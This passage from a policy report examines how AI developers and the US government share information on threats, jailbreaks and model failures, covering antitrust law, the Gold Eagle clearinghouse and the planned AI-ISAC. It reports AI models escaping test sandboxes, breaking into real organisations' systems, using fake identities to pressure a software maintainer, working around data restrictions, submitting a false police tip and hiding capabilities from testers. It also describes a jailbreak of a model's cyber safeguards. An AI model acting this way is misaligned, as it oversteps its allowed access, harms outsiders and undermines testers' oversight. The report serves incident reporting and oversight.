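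The commercial interest probably makes this kind of sharing more dependable, because a developer that reports copying helps protect its own product without admitting fault. For the same reason, the exchange provides little evidence about whether developers would tell each other about failures of their own models.

### What the 2015 Act covers

The 2015 Act would give developers much of the legal protection they want if it applied to what they share. But Congress wrote its definitions with attacks on computer systems and data in mind, so the result for AI depends heavily on the circumstances:

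| Information | Where the Act plausibly applies | Where it probably does not |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen credentials | A thief used an engineer's password to enter a developer's servers | The engineer's personal details, if they don't help others recognize the attack |
| A jailbreak | It makes an AI agent leak a customer's files | It makes a chatbot explain how to produce a poison |
| A banned account | The user was writing malicious software | The user only broke a consumer product's terms of service |
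| A finding that a model deceived its testers | The model also broke into another computer | The model only hid what it could do |

Stolen credentials are the easy case, because the theft is an ordinary computer attack that happens to have an AI company as its victim.

Jailbreaks are harder to fit under the Act, which covers methods of defeating a security control. A model's refusal to answer dangerous questions looks like such a control, and a developer's lawyer could argue that a jailbreak damages the system's integrity by making it do what its maker forbade. A skeptical judge might reply that nobody altered the software or saw data they shouldn't have, and that a recipe for poison doesn't endanger computers.

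It is also uncertain whether the Act covers information about accounts that developers ban for copying their models. The Act excludes violations of consumer terms of service, but that exclusion may not apply to a copier that signed up as a business customer. The developer would still have to explain how collecting answers it was selling harmed its system. The copier's use of fake identities would help the developer's case.

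The Act seems least suited to a model that deceives its testers. Just Security mentions an incident in which an OpenAI model hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. OpenAI could probably share the technical traces of that break-in under the Act, since the definition of a threat does not obviously require a human attacker. But if a model only pretended to be bad at hacking, its developer would have no attack to describe.

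Lawyers disagree about how far the Act applies to AI. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, sees "some merit" in the argument that the Act's existing language covers relevant research shared between developers, though he would prefer an explicit provision. Just Security's contributors write that the Act does not cover the current risks from AI. They had helped draft a bill to fill that gap, so they had a reason to emphasize it. Neither side cites a court decision on the question.

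A developer that shares information outside the Act has to rely on general law. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) thinks most safety cooperation, including the exchange of incident reports, would probably survive an antitrust challenge, but worries that companies will avoid cooperating anyway because they can't be sure.

### Sharing information and agreeing to slow down

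The main federal antitrust law, the Sherman Act, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements almost automatically, including those to fix prices, divide markets or limit output. They judge most others by the more lenient "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. Courts would normally apply this rule to an exchange of jailbreaks, unless the companies also revealed prices or release dates. An agreement to delay new models looks much more like a limit on output.

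Sharing information can be hard to separate in practice from agreeing on how to act. Felstead discusses a scheme in which developers notify each other when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and all of them then pause similar work. The notice is information sharing, and the Forum's agreement already covers such capabilities. The promise to pause creates most of the antitrust risk. If each developer received the notice and decided independently to pause, they would have made no agreement, but a plaintiff who saw them all stop in the same week might allege one.

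To reduce the uncertainty, Felstead suggests that Congress could expand the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which guarantees rule-of-reason treatment for joint research and can limit damages to the actual loss instead of triple that amount. Its protections currently exclude limits on output, so he would add a narrow exception for temporary safety pauses. He also suggests that Congress could instead copy the 2015 Act's antitrust exemption and apply it to AI risks.

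The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could act faster by issuing guidance. In December 2024 they withdrew their 2000 general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, and in February 2026 they asked the public what should replace them. Developers could also describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge the plan.

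In response to the agencies' request, the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market advocacy group, called for a safe harbor, a defined category of cooperation that the agencies would treat as lawful. It argued that the 2014 antitrust statement, which deals with technical data such as malicious addresses, does not adequately cover jailbreaks or data poisoning. Its safe harbor would also cover safety problems that involve no attacker, such as false statements by a model. Covering these problems would help the developer of the hospital's system more than an extension limited to security would.

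Madhavi Singh, writing for ProMarket in April 2026, warned that Project Glasswing could become a front for an illegal cartel. Through the project, Anthropic gave more than 40 companies early access to its Mythos model so they could find and fix flaws in important software. Google could use Mythos to secure its browser, while smaller competitors outside the group had to wait. The members' exchange of technical information and "best practices" could also make them behave more alike. Singh suggested that the coalition seek a business review letter.

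This concern applies to any exchange that admits only large companies. If Forum members fixed a jailbreak that a startup had never heard of, they would gain a commercial advantage as well as a safer product. Letting the startup in would reduce that advantage but also give one more company access to the jailbreak.

Just Security's contributors think business reviews are too slow for urgent threats because they often take months. Singh notes that the Justice Department expedited several during the pandemic. A developer still couldn't request one for each new jailbreak, but it could seek approval for a standing procedure, much as the Electric Power Research Institute did in 2000.

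The Justice Department neither approved AI developers' sharing of information about model copying nor clearly warned against it, so a cautious company lawyer would find little reassurance in its position. In April, Omeed Assefi, the acting head of its Antitrust Division, declined to comment on the sharing except to say that his staff were monitoring the area. He was open to "creative solutions" but wanted to keep "cracking down on unlawful collaborations", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

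### A bill modeled on the 2015 Act

In July 2026, U.S. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). It would exempt sharing information about six kinds of AI risk from antitrust law. The risks include theft or copying by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, help with weapons of mass destruction, and a loss of human control over an AI system. The provision on loss of control mentions "deceptive, evasive, or malicious activity", so it could cover a model that deceived its testers even if it attacked no computer.

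The bill would also let companies agree to delay a model, provided they first notified the Justice Department. A company that relied on the exemption in court would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and only to address a covered risk. Recipients would need internal controls to prevent use of the information for other purposes. The government could still ask a court to stop cooperation that was likely to increase the risks overall.

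These conditions would make abuse harder, but they weaken the assurance that companies want. Safety and commercial motives overlap in cases of model copying, so a developer might struggle to prove that its purpose was exclusively security. The bill allows other purposes to play only an "insubstantial" part.

The exemption would also be limited to antitrust law, so customers who sued over a dangerous fault could still cite what the developer had told its competitors about it.

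Supporters also tried to attach an exemption to the annual defense bill. Representative Bob Latta offered similar language in the House. Senators had at one point secured a narrow version, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, September 2026).

### The waiver and the lawsuit

By then the debate had moved beyond information sharing to cooperation on slowing AI development. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate in slowing development for safety. He asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that companies didn't need to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting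 work. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that OpenAI's policy chief then confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

On September 18, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California, on behalf of subscribers nationwide. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly, which would make subscriptions less valuable. Their evidence is almost entirely public statements. They cite Amodei's request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew the antitrust risk, and Altman's refusal to wait as a sign of intent.

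*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) notes that the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own. They also don't claim that exchanging jailbreaks or threat indicators is unlawful. But their use of Amodei's request could discourage companies from asking publicly whether a new form of sharing is legal. The case also shows the limits of agency guidance, since the Justice Department can promise not to sue but can't promise that subscribers won't.

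The request for a waiver met resistance across the political spectrum. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called it "a ruse". The Trump administration described the companies' campaign for an exemption as "moat-digging", which implies that they want protection from competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Evan Miller instead argued in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

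Most of the antitrust experts whose answers appear in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would help. One warned that industries have long used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. Another feared that Congress would write rules that technology would soon make obsolete. At least one was willing to accept an exemption.

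The Chamber did not say how many experts replied. It had asked them about companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities, so their answers are only indirect evidence about information sharing. An expert who thinks ordinary antitrust law can handle a coordinated delay would presumably think it can also handle an exchange of jailbreaks, which restricts competition much less.

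### How much antitrust explains

Employees of leading developers often say privately that their companies' lawyers block cooperation, according to Just Security. Meserole's testimony supports this for joint action against copying. The Forum's record suggests otherwise for simple sharing, because six competitors have exchanged jailbreaks since 2025 without a new exemption. Antitrust law probably discourages companies from acting together more than it discourages them from warning each other.

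Antitrust risk may also give companies an excuse not to share, as legal objections perhaps did for members of the early ISACs. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that supports the Schiff-Banks bill, argued for the bill on these grounds. In a statement released by Senator Banks's office (2026), he said that once companies can coordinate without legal risk, "they lose the excuse for staying silent". The 2015 Act removed much the same excuse for not sharing ordinary threat indicators, yet few of the early participants in the government's feed sent any.

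## US government channels for AI threat information

Since January 2025, the US government has published a checklist for reporting attacks on AI systems, ordered the creation of an AI-ISAC, opened a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI models discover, and formed a White House task force. Companies can choose whether to use any of these channels.

### The AI playbook

CISA wrote the checklist in its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025) for its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, where its staff work with large technology and security companies. Companies outside the group can also use the checklist.

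Suppose a criminal sends a message with hidden instructions to the AI assistant that answers Bank A's customer emails, and the assistant replies with a customer's account records. The checklist covers ordinary threat indicators, such as the sender's address and the time of the attack. It also covers the criminal's prompt and the assistant's answer, the model's name, version and architecture, any other systems the assistant could reach, the number of people affected and the status of repairs. The bank should also say how confident it is that the activity was malicious. It can email whatever it has, because CISA accepts incomplete reports.

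CISA's staff then check the report, remove identifying details and add what they know from other sources. They can warn other companies, agencies and foreign partners as far as the report's Traffic Light Protocol label allows. They can also notify other victims or help disrupt the criminal's servers.

Such a report would give recipients much of the context they found missing from CISA's automated feed. But a bank that bought its assistant may not know the model's architecture, and the developer may not know about the attack. Legal protection is also incomplete. CISA says the 2015 Act covers AI information only if it qualifies as a threat indicator or a defensive measure. The criminal's prompt probably qualifies, but a description of the model's architecture may not.

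CISA left AI safety, fairness and ethics out of the playbook. It uses "AI safety" to mean risks to human life, health, property or the environment, and tells organizations to handle these through their own procedures. Like the 2015 Act, the playbook therefore probably covers a jailbreak that leaks bank records but not one that produces instructions for making poison.

### The AI-ISAC

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration called for an AI-ISAC to promote sharing AI security threat information "across U.S. critical infrastructure sectors". The Department of Homeland Security leads the work, with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the Office of the National Cyber Director. The AI-ISAC would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of an industry, according to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive.

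The plan's wording suggests a center for banks, utilities and hospitals that use AI or face attackers who do. AI companies do not have their own critical infrastructure sector, although a report covered in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) urged the government to designate one, with CISA as the lead agency. But in February 2026 Nick Andersen, then CISA's head of cybersecurity, spoke of supporting the AI industry itself, and Cybersecurity Dive expected the center to help AI companies share threat information. The government may not have decided whom the center is mainly for.

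Andersen said that a draft memo with several options was going through the agencies and that he knew of no launch date. Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* adds that officials wanted to avoid duplicating what private groups already did and were still looking for the right balance between government and industry leadership. Andersen hoped to design the center well enough that companies wouldn't feel the need to create "a separate, parallel group" later, though six of the largest developers already had such a group, the Frontier Model Forum.

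When President Trump signed a broad order on AI and cybersecurity four months later, it did not mention the AI-ISAC.

### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed that order, Executive Order 14409, on June 2, 2026. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the text published in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with AI companies and infrastructure operators that chose to take part. The Treasury had to consult the National Cyber Director, the National Security Agency and CISA.

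In the order, Trump also told several agencies to design a second route for information, a voluntary process through which a developer could give the government access to an advanced model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The head of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their hacking abilities. Officials may share the results with developers. The order rules out using this process as a basis for mandatory licensing.

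This is the closest the government has come to the 2024 plan for reporting dual-use capabilities, but it covers only cyber capabilities and does not require reporting. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, and notes that those that take part may face more probing questions about their models' design and training data.

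Developers had another reason to hesitate before sharing information with the government. In June, the administration forced Anthropic to take its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos models offline over security worries, then relaxed the order weeks later, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. A developer might fear the same treatment if it shows officials how well its new model can hack. But it might also expect officials to react more harshly if they find out some other way.

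### A flaw's path through Gold Eagle

The clearinghouse opened on July 14, 2026, under the name Gold Eagle. The White House (2026) said Gold Eagle had already begun to take in and prioritize vulnerabilities. The Treasury hosts it, with support from CISA and the Department of Defense.

Gold Eagle is for flaws that AI finds in ordinary software. The "AI" in the order's name for the clearinghouse refers mainly to the tool that discovers the flaw. The flaw could be in an accounting program or in the image-reading code that many camera and scanner makers have copied.

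Suppose a bank uses an AI model to search that code and finds a previously unknown flaw. Ideally, Gold Eagle's staff would have known about the search and kept other participants from spending money to repeat it. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and has long worked on vulnerability disclosure, doubts that this coordination will achieve much. She told Cybersecurity Dive in August that it works only on "the people inside the tent", and that researchers elsewhere will keep scanning whatever they like.

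The bank submits its finding through an intake platform that Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute helped build. The system then has to confirm that the flaw is real, since AI models can produce convincing reports of flaws that don't exist. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security firm Chainguard, thinks these false reports have become a less serious problem as companies have learned to filter their models' output.

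Next, the system looks for duplicates. If three companies search the same code with similar models, they may all report the same flaw, and a volunteer who maintains the code shouldn't have to read three descriptions of it. The system then queues the remaining reports by urgency. CISA and CERT/CC already share a method for this, which sorts flaws into categories instead of giving them a numerical score.

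Selected reports then pass to VINCE, CERT/CC's existing platform for coordinated disclosure, according to *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), a client note from the law firm K&L Gates. There, the camera and scanner makers can learn of the flaw privately and work on a fix. Other descriptions suggest Gold Eagle is more an extension of VINCE than a separate platform, and the government has published little that would settle the question.

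The last step is patching. A White House official told reporters that engineers from industry and government would help fix the flaws. Speed matters because attackers can now use AI to write a working exploit within minutes of learning about a flaw. In March 2026 the security company Mandiant reported that patches were arriving an average of seven days after exploits. A hospital may be unable to update an old scanner, and would then need advice on protecting it another way. Several experts who doubted the rest of the project thought telling operators which flaws to fix first, and how, was a good job for government.

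Reporting to Gold Eagle is relatively easy for the bank because the flaw is in another company's product. The report doesn't embarrass the bank, which may be using one of the affected scanners itself. Even if companies use Gold Eagle heavily, that will therefore be only weak evidence that AI developers would report faults in their own models.

### Capacity and competitors

CERT/CC may not be able to handle the volume of reports. Moussouris said it could not afford enough analysts and that, without more funding, reports could wait weeks or months for review. The Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury had not specifically asked for money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

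Private organizations have also started similar projects. IBM and Red Hat run Lightwell, the Linux Foundation runs Akrites, and Chainguard runs Athena. Alex Stamos, security chief at Corridor, which secures AI-written code, sees no need for the government to step in. Lorenc hopes the projects can work together, but expects most people to keep reporting flaws directly to whoever maintains the software. Both men work for companies in this market, though Lorenc's prediction matches what most researchers already do.

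Critics also questioned the choice of the Treasury. It may have been chosen because large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos, but it has no history of working with security researchers. CERT/CC has spent decades building those relationships, and CISA has spent years. ISACs may help close the gap. WaterISAC's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* tells water utilities that the ISAC is taking part and will pass on what is relevant to them.

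### Confidentiality and liability

Moussouris called a central store of unrepaired flaws "a juicy target". When Gold Eagle opened, its administrators were still working out how to distribute vulnerabilities without leaking them. Two weeks later, K&L Gates noted that the government had not explained how it would protect what companies submitted.

The 2015 Act should help, since its definition of a threat indicator includes vulnerabilities. A senior White House official said that without the Act, the effort would be "fundamentally challenged". But Congress has since extended the Act only to December 11, and K&L Gates warns companies not to assume that it covers a report they send through a university's platform. A court might not regard that as sharing with the federal government. It is also unclear whether the platform counts as part of the Department of Homeland Security process that the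 Act generally requires.

The Software Engineering Institute is a federally funded research center, so it has to be independent and generally may not compete with private companies. A manufacturer can therefore trust it more easily than it could trust a rival. But such centers must fully disclose their affairs to their government sponsor, which for the institute is the Department of Defense. A company that reports a flaw to help the Treasury protect banks may not want the military to learn about it too. The dispute over Tor gave some researchers another reason to be cautious.

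People who find security flaws have weaker legal protection than companies that share information about them. Under Justice Department policy, federal prosecutors should not charge researchers for good-faith security work, but the policy doesn't stop a manufacturer from suing or a state from prosecuting, and a later administration could withdraw it.

Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (September 2026) still treated much of this as unresolved. The firm suggested that contracts with participants could fill some of the gaps. These contracts could include promises of confidentiality, but they couldn't bind a customer who sues over a flaw.

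### The White House task force

On October 4, 2026, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with infrastructure operators, AI companies and civil society groups. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, noted that CISA, which normally works with infrastructure operators, was absent.

A month later, CISA was still missing from public discussion of the task force. Experts interviewed for *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) said the group could stumble without the agency. CISA has relationships with utilities and hospitals that a group of White House advisers would need years to build. It might be advising the task force privately, and it still helps run Gold Eagle.

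CISA may also have less to offer since losing AI security experts in staff cuts. In May, an unnamed industry source told Axios that the cuts had made it harder for companies to know whom to share threat intelligence with (*Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*, 2026). A new task force adds another possible recipient.

At the task force's November 12 meeting, vice chair Emil Michael of the Defense Department described progress on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information, according to a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). Members also discussed how to let infrastructure companies describe attacks and vulnerabilities without fear of legal consequences.

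Recent events explain the interest in standards. After the OpenAI model's attack on Hugging Face over the summer, OpenAI and other developers disclosed more cases of AI agents escaping their test environments, often weeks or months after the fact. Independent researchers had found some of these cases first. CISA's playbook was available throughout, and a break-in by an AI agent is similar enough to an ordinary cyberattack to fit its checklist. Some developers may have told the government privately before they told the public. If they didn't, having a voluntary channel was not enough to make them report promptly.

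In November, GAO also addressed the subject in *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), for which auditors reviewed research and brought together experts from government, industry and universities. Several experts named insufficient data sharing as a key challenge for companies that use AI to defend themselves. GAO lists better sharing of threat information among 16 options for policymakers, but does not present them as recommendations.

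In one of GAO's examples, from February 2026, an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services in a widespread attack that exploited stolen passwords. Each service's developer may have seen only part of what the attacker was doing. An AI-ISAC that included developers could have let them share what they saw.

### What has no channel

None of these arrangements would take the hospital's report about the missing drug allergy. The playbook excludes risks to health, Gold Eagle handles patchable software flaws, and the AI-ISAC's mandate covers only security threats. A health regulator might investigate, but it would have no obvious way to warn the model's users in other industries.

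A developer that discovers its model can help someone make a biological weapon has only a partial route for reporting this to the government. The tests under Executive Order 14409 measure hacking ability. Earlier agreements gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI but didn't cover other frontier AI developers. Access for testing also doesn't provide a way to warn the people who would have to prepare for the danger.

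None of these channels clearly covers a model that deceives its testers without attacking any computer. The Congressional Research Service sees Executive Order 14409 as part of a shift in federal policy from AI safety, such as making models follow human values, to protecting AI from outside threats. The standards Michael described might eventually require a developer to report such deception. But other developers would not know to check their own models for it unless officials could also share the details.

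## Which kinds of AI information the model fits

Bank A's three phishing addresses were easy to share. The same outsiders threatened other banks, and Bank B's mail filter could load the addresses in a standard format and act on them at once. Bank A was the target and could expect warnings in return from banks it would deal with repeatedly. The addresses had little value to a competitor, and a leak would have done little harm.

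These seven conditions hold to very different degrees for the main kinds of information that AI developers might share:

| Condition | Misuse by outsiders | Jailbreaks and other model vulnerabilities | Failures of the model itself | Dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common outside attacker | Yes | Yes, once criminals find the method | No | Not yet |
| Recipients can act at once | Often, by closing accounts | They can test at once, but fixes are partial | They can search their records, but retraining takes longer | No, preparation takes months |
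| Standard format | Only for items such as addresses and files | Early attempts | Early attempts | No |
| A victim who gains by sharing | Partly, since the main victim is often someone else | Partly, if others report flaws in return | Rarely, since the developer is at fault | No |
| Low competitive value | Mostly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Little danger if leaked | Mostly | No | Usually | No |
| Many repeated dealings | Yes | Yes | Uncertain | No |

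### Misuse by outsiders

Information about misuse is the closest to ordinary threat information, because the developer is describing someone else's wrongdoing. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one case, a suspected Russian espionage group that used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, targeted more than 20 organizations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic published one operator's online handle, the names of the group's malicious programs and indicators that others can search for. It hopes the findings will help other developers recognize similar patterns on their own platforms.

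Anthropic and Microsoft each saw part of this operation. Anthropic could see what the group asked its models to do, and Microsoft had published a report on one of the group's methods in July, two months before Anthropic's report. An ISAC might have helped them combine what they knew sooner. They may have done so anyway, since Anthropic says it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate, though it doesn't name them or give dates. Companies this large probably know whom to contact. An ISAC would make more difference to a startup whose models the group might try next, or to hotels, because the group had also broken into companies that run their guest networks.

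In another case, criminals stole a company's access key, a kind of password that lets its software use an AI model, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organizations. An AI developer can cancel a stolen key as soon as it learns of the theft. But the company that lost the key may notice first, so an exchange limited to AI developers might never hear about it.

Some of the published indicators, such as file fingerprints, may not stay useful for long, because the Russian group used AI to alter its programs whenever security products began to detect them. A description of how the group works with a model should last longer, but there is no established machine-readable format for one. Gekker and colleagues want to extend STIX and similar standards to threats specific to AI. They think nearly everything else depends on first agreeing on a classification of AI security incidents.

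Sharing account details also puts innocent users at risk. A researcher who tests a model's safeguards can look like a criminal, and if every developer acted on one company's report about her, she could lose access to all the leading models at once.

### A jailbreak that reached the White House

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with safeguards meant to keep users from getting help with cyberattacks. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), researchers at Amazon found a way around the safeguards within days and promptly told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of other developers'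 models.

The administration contacted Anthropic on June 12 and demanded that it fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. The Commerce Department set a 90-minute deadline, then ordered the company to get approval before letting any foreign national use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it took both models offline for everyone by 10 p.m. that day. A person familiar with the company said the government had given no earlier sign that it considered Fable a national security threat.

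An ISAC could hardly have warned Anthropic much faster. Amazon and Anthropic both belong to the Frontier Model Forum, whose agreement already covers jailbreaks, though it is unclear whether Amazon used the Forum's channel or contacted Anthropic directly. Either way, Anthropic, which could work on the problem, learned of it before the government did.

The two companies and the government had no agreed way to judge how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic argued that it was simple and that people could do the same with other available models. Officials thought it unlocked dangerous capabilities. A center with its own analysts could have tried the jailbreak on several companies' models and told everyone what it found. If Anthropic was right, the other developers needed the warning too. On June 18, Politico reported that Anthropic and the government planned to develop a joint framework for judging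 future jailbreaks. An ISAC could maintain such a framework for all developers.

Even a trusted assessment might not have prevented the order. The National Security Agency had been pushing for export controls before Fable's launch, according to press reports that Herrera and Nolan cite, and the administration had already quarreled with Anthropic over military use of its models. Traffic Light Protocol labels would not have stopped Jassy either, since they restrict what recipients may share and Amazon was the source. A center could write stricter rules into its contracts, but a rule that kept a company from telling the government about a danger would be hard to defend.

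The case may make developers more cautious about whom they let test their models. Amazon had reported the flaw, and Anthropic lost its best models for weeks as a result. A month earlier, the Frontier Model Forum had warned that information sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear regulatory penalties. Amazon had conflicting interests. It had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it also stood to lose from the order.

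Jailbreaks are more dangerous to share than phishing addresses because no complete fix is known. A company that receives a new jailbreak can test it on its own model the same day, but if the method leaks, criminals may be able to use it for a long time. A center would therefore have to limit the full text to the few people at each company who repair safeguards, and send everyone else a description.

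### Model failures in the summer of 2026

When a model fails without being attacked, developers have no common adversary to unite them, but a series of incidents in 2026 shows that they can still learn from each other's failures.

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. The intrusion took place over five days, and the models were apparently looking for the answers to their test, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The news led Anthropic to search its own records, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It began on July 23 and checked 141,006 test runs. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems. It notified the organizations on July 27 and the public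 on July 30. Neither of the two organizations it had reached had noticed the intrusions.

OpenAI's public statement had the same effect as an ISAC alert. Anthropic had held the evidence of its own failures for months but looked for it only after OpenAI described a similar one.

The next incident suggests what a faster, private channel might have added. From July 25 to 28, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, tested the hacking skills of seven models. It deliberately gave them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), models acted against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. AISI found no resulting harm.

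AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on July 28, and the institute stopped the tests within an hour. It notified GitHub, which hosts the project, and worked with it to warn the affected users before telling the public on August 4. Anthropic was still seeking details then, and Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes the company as looking forward to learning more with AISI.

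Anthropic had stopped all its own cyber tests on July 23, two days before AISI's began, because it suspected that Claude had reached the internet. If it had sent an alert to everyone who tested its models, AISI might have cut off internet access or watched the runs as they happened. Neither organization mentions such an alert in its first report. This is probably the best example of where an ISAC could have helped, but only if its members included evaluators as well as developers. The Forum's exchange is limited to its member companies.

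AISI might also have ignored the alert. It went ahead with the test even though OpenAI's disclosure had been public for four days. It later admitted it had been too slow to reconsider the risk of internet access as models became more capable.

A center could also have warned other customers of the supplier involved. The tests in Anthropic's incidents all came from Irregular, which also works for other AI developers and for governments. A misunderstanding between the two companies left the tests with internet access that neither knew about. Irregular's other customers had reason to check their own arrangements, just as banks need to know when a shared supplier has a problem. Irregular could have told them directly, but a center would not have to depend on the supplier to report its own mistake.

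### Early explanations can be wrong

Gekker and colleagues advise an exchange to value speed and usefulness over completeness. That works well for a malicious address, but a hasty account of a model failure can mislead recipients about the cause. In July, Anthropic thought its incidents were closer to operational failures than to a fault in the models, because Claude had said it believed it was in a simulation. In September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic (2026) concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that favored continuing the task. A developer that relied on the July report might have checked its network settings and left its training unchanged.

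Anthropic also found a fourth incident, from January, in records that its first search had missed. It came across them while gathering files for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. Anthropic has since agreed to let METR investigate all four incidents, with broad access to records and permission for employees to share confidential information. Members of an ISAC decide what to report. METR's work more closely resembles an accident investigation because it can look for what Anthropic overlooked. An exchange could still distribute METR's findings to other developers.

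### Sharing tests instead of fixes

It is debatable how much one developer's failure can teach another. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, a count that Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) repeats. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35 runs, and the other five models in none of their 44. The problem therefore seems to have been mostly Anthropic's, although the runs were not independent, because one agent left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used.

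Later experiments support both sides. When Anthropic recreated a test that had no permitted solution, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer Claude models. But *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found similar problems in other companies' models. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

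The fix for such a failure is hard to share. Anthropic can change how it trains Claude, but OpenAI would have to find out what works for its own models, and neither company wants to reveal its training methods. Tests are easier to share. Anthropic built some of its new tests from incidents that other companies had disclosed, including the attack on Hugging Face. It also published the full record of one of its own incidents so that others could study it.

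For model failures, a test may be the nearest equivalent of a threat indicator. Another developer can run it to learn whether its own model has the same problem, without knowing why the first model failed. But a test is less reliable than an indicator such as an internet address. Anthropic warns that its newer models took harmful actions in a simulation only after stating that it was simulated, so they might behave differently in the real world.

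Developers can also copy each other's precautions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published in August, describes a monitor that blocks a model's action, ends the task and alerts a person if the model tries to escape its test environment. The general design would work for any developer, and describing it gives away little of commercial value.

### Failures that harm outsiders

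On October 9, Anthropic disclosed a group of milder incidents in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions on data and used a software flaw to run commands on a server. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House and said the practical effects were minimal. It withheld the organizations' names, partly at their request, and left out some details, so as not to expose weaknesses in their systems.

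A closed exchange could have given other developers some of the missing detail under an AMBER label, if the affected organizations agreed. That detail would have helped developers search their records for the same behavior, but it would not have helped the affected organizations much.

In one of these cases, on July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was practicing tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it filled in a form about unsolved murders on a Philadelphia police site and indicated it might have information. The police learned of this on October 7, when Anthropic told them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found the tip in their records, marked as spam. Because it had never reached them, the 81-day delay did no apparent damage to an investigation. A more convincing tip could have wasted detectives' time or given a family false hope.

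Unlike Bank A, which knew that someone had attacked it and could decide whom to tell, the police had the false tip on file but didn't know that it came from an AI model. Only Anthropic could make the connection, and it had to admit its own mistake. An ISAC for AI developers would have alerted other developers but not the police. MS-ISAC could have warned state and local agencies to look out for forms filled in by AI agents, but only after a developer had told it about the problem.

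People in this position need the developer to notify them directly, as companies notify customers after a data breach. Sharing among developers might prevent the next incident, but it can't replace that notice. A developer might also feel it has done enough once it has told its peers.

### Dangerous capabilities

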